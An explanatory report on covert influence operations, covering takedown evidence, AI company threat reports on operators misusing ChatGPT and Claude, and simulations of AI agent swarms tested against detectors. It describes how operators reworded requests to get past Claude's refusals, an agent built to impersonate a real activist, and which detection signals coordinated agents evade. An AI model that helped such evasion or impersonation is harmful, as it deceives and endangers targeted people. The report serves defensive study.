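Removing a fake network would probably cause less backlash, because its followers may not notice it is gone. It would probably also bring a smaller benefit. Among participants who saw anything from the 49 deceptive networks in the weeks before the 2020 election, posts from those networks made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Removing so little can hardly change a typical user's feed, though it could matter more to a small group targeted by a network.

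Several other studies concern January 2021, when Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. Their results are mixed:

- Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a survey. These users immediately began sharing news from more ideologically extreme sources, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Similar Reddit users showed neither change.
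- *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-sceptical content fell sharply in the right-wing community that lost the accounts, although part of the decrease later reversed.
- Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, studied a related event, the six weeks in which the social network Parler was offline. Activity on other fringe sites rose in that time.

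All of this evidence involves real people, many of them angry, who knew exactly what the companies had done. It is therefore a poor guide to the effects of quietly removing fake accounts that pose as nurses and engineers.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) simulated a takedown. It identified 178 coordinated accounts that had together retweeted 12 misleading posts 237 times. Removing the nine most active accounts would have prevented 18.6% of those retweets and left five of the posts with no coordinated support. Removing 30 accounts would have prevented 37.1% of the retweets, but still left only five posts without such support. The platform would have needed to know beforehand which posts were misleading, and the simulation assumes that no other accounts would have replaced those removed. It also measures amplification, not what readers believed.

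Platforms could also limit how far a network's posts travel. In experiments during the 2020 election, Facebook users whose feeds contained no reshares, or showed posts in chronological order, saw less from deceptive networks. But they also used Facebook less, and too few participants had seen any network content for Appel and colleagues to tell whether the drop came from the change in what feeds showed or from the reduced use.

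Meta could get better evidence on takedowns without leaving any influence network online for longer. Investigators finish their cases at different times anyway, so Meta could use Thomas and Wahedi's design to compare the audiences of networks removed early with those of networks removed late. It would also have to survey those audiences, because click logs can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

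### What a count of removals measures

The number of accounts or networks a platform removes shows how much work it has done, but not how much harm it has avoided. In one study, Rally Forge's network reached 13.4 million Facebook users, while eight of the others reached fewer than 1,000 each.

Figures for each network's reach would be more informative than a count of the networks caught. If Meta had caught 46 of the 49 networks before they posted anything, it could have announced a 94% success rate. But if the three it missed had been the largest, nearly 80% of the Facebook users who saw any of the 49 networks would still have seen one. Low reach would not always mean little harm, however, because a network may not need a large audience to drive a dozen journalists off a platform.

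## How live campaigns use AI

In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published a forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected AI to make propaganda cheaper, which would attract new operators and bring more work to firms that sell influence. Operators would publish more and could try new methods, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. AI text might also persuade readers better than clumsy translations had, and it might be harder to trace because operators would no longer need to paste the same message into every account.

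Nearly three years later, in November 2025, Graphika reported on how operators were using AI. It found that they were working faster and, as forecast, producing more, but the content was low quality and the extra volume had not brought a larger audience. The content got little organic reach, meaning attention from real users that nobody had bought or faked.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have since described more than two dozen live operations that used AI. In most of them, reach depended far more on who distributed the material than on how the operators produced it.

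### AI in the networks Meta removed

Every influence network that Meta described in August 2026 used some generative AI that the company could identify. A year earlier, AI content had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. But "some generative AI" can mean anything from one AI-generated profile picture to an automated system that produces text, images and video, so the finding doesn't show how much each campaign depended on AI.

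The clearest case of automation was the influence-for-hire network run from Israel, which had 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and four Pages. Its main accounts posed as news sources, religious organisations and activists for audiences in eight countries, and clusters of cruder fake accounts commented on their posts. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". They connected the clusters to a commercial AI model through its API (an interface for software), and the model wrote comments to suit each post.

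The operators wanted the posts to look popular so that the platform would show them to real people. This may have worked, since about 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts and the operators spent only about $100 on ads. Meta doesn't say how many of those followers were real.

The Russian network behind the fake International Burke Institute used AI more elaborately and achieved much less. Its invented analysts and journalists had AI-generated portraits and appeared in videos with matching faces. They promoted a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that supposedly measured countries' independence. The operators spent about $6,400 on ads, but only about 200 accounts followed the network's Pages and another 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

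By contrast, Meta's nine case studies all mention AI except those on the two networks with the largest Page followings. One is the network of freelancers in France and Spain. The other, with about 64,600 followers, is the Russian network that included people once suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency. Given Meta's general statement, both must have used some AI. They also spent the most on ads. The freelancers paid about 12 cents per Page follower, while the Burke operators paid about $32, although some of the Burke ads may not have been meant to attract followers.

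AI could vary a campaign's text without hiding its coordination. A network linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its fake local news sites. But some of the accounts promoting its messages posted identical material in very quick succession, which suggested that a script was posting it.

Meta had not yet seen threat actors make extensive use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Meta claims that behavioural detection still works, but its only evidence is the networks it caught, which can't show how many others AI helped to escape. The Burke case also doesn't quite fit the claim, because Meta found that network after reviewing information from OpenAI.

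Leads from AI companies could provide a better test, because those companies find operations by a different route. Suppose that in one year OpenAI finds ten operations with Facebook accounts, and Meta has already found four of them by itself. Meta's detection rate for that group is 40%. If it found 12 networks altogether, a rough estimate of the number active would be:

active networks ≈ found by Meta × found by OpenAI ÷ found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

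Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so each company would have to leave out cases that began with a tip from the other. It also assumes that operators who use ChatGPT are about as easy for Meta to find as those who don't. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than a list of successes, but the companies don't publish the figures needed to make one.

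### What an AI company can and can't see

An AI company sees what an operator asks for, but not what happens to the result. If the dam consultant had ChatGPT polish a monthly report to her client, OpenAI could read a document that Facebook would never see.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that once an operation goes live, the company's investigators rely on public posts, other companies' data and published research. They can search online for a draft's exact wording, but they won't find private messages or posts a platform has already deleted.

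Operators also use more than one model. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an operation called "A2Z". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the actor behind it to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025. OpenAI's ban may have driven the actor to Anthropic's models, or the actor may have used both all along. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings in detail.

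Each company saw a different part of the Burke operation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the institute. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the operators had used ChatGPT for promotional posts, but OpenAI's models had not generated the institute's website content. Some articles on the site were years old or credited to the wrong author. One appeared to be a copy of a Cambridge University Press original, credited to a professor at another university. Meta could see the accounts, the ads and the payments in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

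The published cases don't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. An AI company can also have a stake in the cases it reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who criticised American data centres, and a related group of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity, but still called the targeting significant because AI infrastructure matters to American technological leadership. The facts may well be right, but OpenAI's business depends on that infrastructure, so the company is not a neutral judge of their importance.

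### Six posts from one prompt

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains an accidental experiment on what gives AI content an audience. In a case it called "Fish Food", OpenAI banned a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

One user asked ChatGPT for a batch of short posts and received seven. OpenAI found six of them on X, each published by a different account. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

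That conclusion is reasonable, but follower numbers don't explain the whole difference. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its post got more than 2,600 times as many views. The topic, the timing or X's recommendations could account for the rest. Because AI wrote all six posts, the comparison also can't show whether a human author would have done better. Testing that would require publishing AI-written and human-written posts from the same accounts.

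The same user asked ChatGPT to help with commercial proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000 and included large events and a network of local agents. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these plans. It placed the operation at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the posts had spread widely on social media but mainstream news outlets had not picked them up.

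### A professor who doesn't exist

OpenAI began another of its February investigations after a lead from Meta. It banned a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user was writing articles and social media posts about African politics. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, so OpenAI named the operation "No Bell".

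The user mostly wrote to ChatGPT in English but sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian, attributing them to a manager. A social media company would rarely see that exchange. The posts went to Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One of them, Kenya Watchtower, was previously called Farmtown5, so the operators had probably bought it from an unrelated supplier. The user also asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and an image that appeared to come from Gemini became another Page's banner.

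The Pages attracted few followers. One had about 3,000 when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. The longer articles did better because real African news websites published them, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. A photograph published with his name also appeared on the old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

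An operation in Argentina had similar results. People in several countries used ChatGPT to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Their instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. They also complained about *Rolling Stone* Argentina's coverage of Rudnev in comments under the magazine's posts about music. Typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites published the operation's articles.

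OpenAI rated both operations at the low end of Category Four because of these articles. In each case the operators had failed to build their own audience and reached readers by getting an editor to publish their work. ChatGPT helped with the writing, but a human-written article accepted by the same editor would reach the same readers.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The longest of OpenAI's February cases concerns one ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's prime minister. The six-part draft plan included fake complaints from foreign residents, accusations of far-right leanings and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

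At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five main topics from the plan, leaving out Inner Mongolia, so the operators had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. It included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot, next to cartoons of Takaichi. Many of the accounts were created in late October.

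The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it's impossible to tell whether the refusal delayed or weakened it. The first hashtag was awkward Japanese, and in November accounts with the same cartoons switched to a more natural version. Almost nobody saw either hashtag. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. Some posts had probably disappeared before OpenAI looked, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

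The user also asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert work against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to these reports, one province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams. The user's own unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

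The operators relied mainly on other AI models. The user wrote that teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with an image-recognition model called YOLOv8. An operator who downloads such a model can run it on local computers, where no AI company can read the prompts or close the account. OpenAI learned about the operation because somebody used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. It couldn't confirm that the teams had used the models the user named, but none of the campaign material it found online appeared to come from its own models.

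Posts that nobody shares may still do harm when the operators want to silence a particular person. The status reports mention more than 100 tactics, including flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts and targeting their families and mental health. One describes fake obituaries and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such posts in 2023. Another status report claims that officers posed as American immigration officials to warn a critic in the United States that the critic's statements had broken the law.

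The user also claimed that the operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but in late November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for his name returned impostor accounts using his photograph. According to the status reports, some targets became less active or gave up. The user had an obvious reason to exaggerate these successes, so only interviews with the targets could establish how many fell silent.

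### Nine operations that used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence cases it had disrupted since December 2025. The people behind them ranged from government officials to one person in rural Bangladesh. "Not given" in the table means Anthropic's account contains no Breakout rating for that case.

| Case | Who Anthropic linked it to | What they used Claude for | Breakout category |
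|---|---|---|---|
| A radio station in the Central African Republic | Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and performance scores | Four |
| About 70 fake news sites aimed at six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Writing articles and giving real news a political slant | Two |
| An election platform for Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Voter targeting and software to manage about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
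| Russian state media | Staff and contractors working for outlets such as Sputnik and RT | Articles, captions and scripts | Not given |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Three state propaganda institutions | Plans, manuals, personas and lists of targets | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One operator, with no proven link to the party it supported | Headlines, stories and image prompts in batches | Three |
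| An exiled Iranian opposition movement | People working for the movement's media outlets | Impersonation, profiles of people in Iran, social media content | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | An unidentified local operator who also promoted shops | Batches of 50 posts meant to sound spontaneous | One |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghostwritten testimony, files on politicians and reporters | Three |

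Anthropic found seven of the nine cases through its own detection or investigations. The Central African case began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI.

The operations with the widest real audiences already had somewhere to publish. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator supplied material to Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on FM. Staff of Russian state outlets used Claude for additional copy-editing. A former editor at Sputnik Moldova produced false claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 election, and a chain of outlets repeated them as if each had independently confirmed them.

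LKM, which had to build its own outlets, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but drew little visible response from real people. Its software prompted Claude for articles in a fixed format and sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different countries. The varied text didn't hide the network. On 11 September 2025, its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. The sites also shared hosting that connected all of them to one account.

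The Bangladeshi operation was the most automated. A program called "fake_news_3.py" used Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Claude couldn't generate images, so the operator probably sent the prompts to another company's model. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance. One person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories this way, rotating through 29 Claude accounts. The operator still chose which party to support, who its enemies were and what tone to use, asking for language simple enough for "even village people". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that they had reached a wider audience.

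The Iranian opposition case comes closest to the 2023 forecast of propaganda delivered through private conversation. The operators shared an AI agent built on Claude, with memory files that held their doctrine, approved sources and lists of banned words. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then told it that it was him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of people in Iran, and sorted their targets by details such as occupation and arrest history.

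Anthropic put this operation in Category Two, well below the radio station, but that rating reflects little of what happens in private conversations. The operation could be far more dangerous to the people in its files than anything they might see in a feed, especially if someone else obtained their profiles.

Anthropic is less clear about the Emirati case. It says in its overview that somebody delivered the ghostwritten testimony at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in the case study it says it can't confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. This affects the rating, because influence on a UN body could belong in a higher category than Three.

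### What operators did when a model refused

Claude declined some requests in these cases, but the operators usually worked around its refusals. The operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources. Claude also objected to the political weighting in a system for scoring the radio station's staff, but the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the system. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

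Refusals seem to block individual requests more often than whole projects. The operators in the Central African case asked Claude for many things that looked like ordinary office work, such as job descriptions, contracts and staff reviews. A model that sees only one of these requests may have no reason to refuse it, so the provider has to look at all of the account's activity.

But these cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are. If an operator gives up after a model refuses, there is no campaign to study. To measure the effect, a company could sample accounts whose requests its model had refused and check how many later got the same help by rewording their requests. This check would still miss people who switched to an open-weight model.

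### The first Category Five

The operators of the highest-rated influence operation OpenAI had disrupted used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using it for campaign material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the operation, a Russian campaign in Latin America called "Dark Clark", in October 2026. The campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that the company rated Category Five, the level for material that a celebrity or leading politician amplifies.

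The operation's front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators apparently controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators recruited local people who did real research without knowing they were working for Russians. These employees, not AI, produced most of the centre's original content.

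The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online, and a number of the false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that the operators also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

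The internal reports exposed the operation. Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. People tend to exaggerate in reports to a superior, as the Social Design Agency did, but the fact-checks and denials are independent evidence that some of the stories spread.

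OpenAI saw possible connections to Politology, the organisation that Anthropic had linked to the radio station in Bangui a month earlier. If both companies are right, Politology's people used ChatGPT in one region and Claude in another, and neither company could have seen all of their work. In both regions they also used AI to manage an organisation of real people, a use that the 2023 forecast hardly discussed.

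The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed at the same time used AI more for writing. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitches to editors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI identified almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

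Public account information on Instagram and X exposed one of the seven, "an American freelance writer" called Ervin B. Hoskins. Instagram placed his account in Iran, and X showed that he connected through an Android app from West Asia. An editor could have checked both before publishing his work.

### What the GoLaxy papers show

Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a more ambitious system than any operation discussed so far. Researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised them in August 2025. According to the papers, the company could profile individual people, create personas to suit them and adapt its messages as they responded. It had also collected data on members of the US Congress. The company disputed this account of its work.

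The papers are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell, and the data on politicians suggests whom its clients might have wanted to reach. But the papers contain far more claims than evidence of deployment. A description of a persona that adapts to its target doesn't show that such a persona was ever used, or that it worked better than a person with a list of talking points.

Other sellers have promised more than investigators could confirm they delivered. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform advertised a "military-grade" system, and its own dashboard recorded millions of views. Anthropic couldn't verify the figures and found no sign that the operation had reached authentic communities. The status reports of the "cyber special operations" are stronger evidence because OpenAI matched some of their claims to a rare hashtag, fake obituaries and impostor accounts. Investigators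 would need to find the accounts GoLaxy's system used and recover their conversations to show that it had run as described.

### When chatbots repeat a false story

In October 2026, a fake video of James Talarico, a Democratic politician from Texas, circulated online, and chatbots repeated the false story. One case can't show how often this happens. It could happen because a chatbot that searches the web before answering relies on the pages it finds, and soon after a false story appears, most of those pages may repeat it because fact-checkers haven't finished their work.

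Several of the operations described here produced material that a chatbot could mistake for confirmation. LKM designed its articles to raise its fake sites in search rankings. The former Sputnik Moldova editor got the same claim into several outlets, and the Burke Institute's operators placed invented research papers on real academic websites. These methods also deceive people who search for themselves, so they don't prove that the operators had chatbots in mind.

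Meta says it filters material from known influence operations out of the data it uses to train its models. This filtering can't remove material from operations nobody has identified, and it doesn't help when a chatbot reads a new page during a search. People who hear a false story from a chatbot may never see the account that first posted it, or notice that the account is two weeks old and in the wrong country. They also aren't counted in the video's views, so even a platform with complete records of its own users would underestimate how many people the story reached.

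## Simulated campaigns run by AI agents

In the live campaigns that Meta and the AI companies have described, people still chose the targets and the message. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in the journal *Science*, considered what could happen if AI agents took over those decisions too. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that:

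- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and people's replies
- need little human supervision
- can operate across several platforms

With a swarm, the dam consultant would state her aim once. The nurse, the engineer and the student would then decide for themselves whom to befriend and which posts to boost.

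*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reports no clear evidence yet that anyone runs a fully autonomous swarm at scale. It distinguishes AI-assisted writing, centrally managed fake personas and adaptive campaigns run by many agents, and describes swarms that revise their own goals as speculative. Most current cases fit the first two categories. According to the paper, mixed teams of people and AI will probably come before full autonomy.

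### Evidence and forecast in the swarm argument

The *Science* article begins with the Internet Research Agency (IRA), whose tweets had no detectable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues use it to illustrate the limits of human operators, who are expensive, slow and unable to test many versions of a message. AI agents could map communities, run huge numbers of small experiments and stay active for years.

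The idea that AI would improve on the IRA's measured results is a conjecture. The IRA's tweets mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and cheaper labour doesn't change who follows whom. Graphika also found that operators using AI published more without gaining a larger audience, which counts against the conjecture.

Other parts of the argument have better support. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* also cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. These results suggest that agents can write persuasively, but a swarm would also have to get strangers to pay attention to it.

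Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they forecast "conditional claims". The main one is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgement is reliable only if its members judge independently. A swarm could fake agreement among communities that rarely talk to one another. It could also harass critics until they withdraw, or spread doubts about courts and election officials.

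The forecast with the most field evidence is that operators will fill the web with text meant to end up in AI training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to read and get few human visitors, so it may well be aimed mainly at the software that collects training data. This is an inference from the sites' design and traffic, which don't show how much of the text has influenced any model.

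Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences but test none of them. Platforms would run detectors continuously under outside audit, offer users "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts, and stop paying for synthetic engagement. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of research groups and other institutions, would pool evidence. Stronger proof of identity could include accounts that are verified but anonymous, though the researchers warn that many people have no identity papers and that dissidents may need to stay hidden. They consider defensive agents that post labelled counter-messages perhaps the most dangerous measure, because a government could use them to suppress dissent.

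The article predicts that attackers will adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, so its aim is to make swarms more costly to run and easier to discover. It also recommends testing detectors against simulated swarms.

### Four artificial platforms

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm among real users, so they build artificial platforms or add invented accounts to copies of real data. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents cooperate. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns on a larger scale, and three members of that team had also worked on the *Science* article. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) and *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors. The testbed *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) feeds its agents live posts from Bluesky while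 keeping them off the real network.

| Study | Campaign accounts | Other accounts | Real data used for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | 10 | 40 agents | Profiles of Twitter users from the 2020 US election, but nothing from real operations |
| Olejnik and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 agents | None on how far real people are persuaded |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | 5 to 20 channels | Up to 195 real Telegram channels, or a simulated version of them | 1.07 million Telegram messages from March to August 2025 |
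| Qiao and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,907 real Reddit accounts | A year of activity in six Reddit news communities, to June 2024 |

None of the four modelled its campaign on the records of a particular operation.

### What agents with a common goal do

Orlando and colleagues simulated a campaign with fifty agents, all run by one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten of the agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten had at the start. Half of the other forty agents sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

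The team compared three set-ups and ran each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign agents had only the goal. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they reviewed their results together every five rounds and proposed strategies, and a separate agent selected the five most common ideas.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates listed | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
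|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts that agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents who know who their teammates are coordinate nearly as much as agents who plan together. But the paper describes the test inconsistently. The main text says the agents received no explicit guidance on coordinating, while an appendix says the prompt listing the teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the increase in coordination may come from agents following those instructions.

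The set-up with no list is more informative for detection. In it, 82% of the agents' re-shares were of teammates' posts, compared with about 18% if they had chosen accounts at random. The private hashtag probably helped them find one another. The study describes no moderation, so the agents also had nothing to gain by looking unrelated.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) tested whether inserting agents could shift opinion in a simulated group. Adding 80 opposing agents raised the proportion "against" by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism, although individual messages looked ordinary.

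IO Factory also tracks opinions. Its campaigns go through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and a manager agent sends the operators private guidance. Each simulated civilian has an opinion between 0 and 10. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. A fixed formula then updates the opinion:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × individual weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

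Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 pairs of simulations for each of two designs, with the operators present in only one run of each pair. Compared with the runs without operators, one campaign raised average trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and the other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three differences were statistically significant.

But the formula moves opinions in the direction of any relevant post, so a thousand accounts pushing the same way could hardly have produced any other result. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the effect, even if the campaign stayed the same. The paper states that its figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation also had one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that would require ten million fake accounts on a platform with 100 million users.

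IO Factory is more useful for finding which measurements might mislead. Opinion moved equally far on Russia and on eating insects, but at the end 2.9% of the civilians' measured posts were about Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects. An analyst tracking what the civilians discussed would have thought the Russian message was doing much better.

### Text, timing and links

TeleTwin comes closest to a controlled test of detection. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model write campaigns about invented organisations and vague rumours. Each campaign channel imitated the style of a real one and mixed campaign posts with ten ordinary posts a day. The researchers added these channels to a copy of real Telegram data and published nothing on Telegram itself. Since they knew which channels were fake, they could score five detectors using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

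| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the same post | 1.00 | Each channel uses its own wording | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | Uninformative |
| Timing | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | Channels post over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
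| Similar words | Reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague rumours with no distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | One vague rumour a day per channel | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Text can help by showing that a machine wrote a post or that several accounts are making the same point. The evidence on recognising machine-written posts is mixed. In BotSim, where GPT-4o mini wrote the bots' posts, a text-based method that had been 96% accurate on a 2015 set of Twitter bots was only 51% accurate, below the 66% it would have scored by labelling every account human. In TeleTwin, a classifier could usually tell simulated posts from the same channels' real posts, with an AUC of 0.96, but it had learned from labelled examples of one model's writing, which a platform facing an unknown model wouldn't have. The models that wrote the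 posts all date from 2024, and operators can now use much better ones.

For BotSim, Qiao and colleagues retrained their 11 detection methods on each dataset, and several did poorly on the new AI bots even when trained on labelled examples of them. This is arguably more worrying than the finding Antonakaki and Ioannidis mistakenly attribute to the study, that detectors trained on traditional datasets lose accuracy on AI bots.

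Comparing the meaning of posts works much better, even when half of a campaign's channels write in Russian and half in English. It stops being practical for quieter campaigns, where only one in every 11 posts belonged to the campaign, compared with four in every 14 in the louder ones. For a quiet campaign, the method had an AUC of 0.94, but on average only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was part of the campaign. That average was 0.3 when the channels also restated the rumour in their own borrowed voices.

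The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. When set to catch 80% of the channels in that hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that relay the same sources, which makes them look coordinated whatever their motives.

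Timing is weaker evidence when agents run a campaign, because they don't need to work in shifts. Schneider and colleagues found that the IRA's Reddit accounts were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC. They interpret this as an attempt to reach Americans in the morning, but those hours were also mid-afternoon in Saint Petersburg, when the agency's staff would have been at work. Timing may still expose careless operators, as it did with LKM's fake news sites.

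Shared links are still excellent evidence when they exist. An operator who wants readers to visit a website has to direct them there, but one who only wants to spread an opinion can do without links, as Doppelganger eventually did on Meta's apps.

### Shared targets, infrastructure and account history

The best reason to expect some behavioural signals to persist is that a campaign needs a target, however much it varies its wording and timing. The consultant can't campaign against the dam unless some of her accounts mention it, attack its supporters or boost others who do. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the overlap in what campaign agents re-shared was about two and a half to three times that of ordinary agents.

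A real case supports the same conclusion. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Text classifiers could not distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination made them detectable, because they formed a dense cluster that replied to and retweeted one another.

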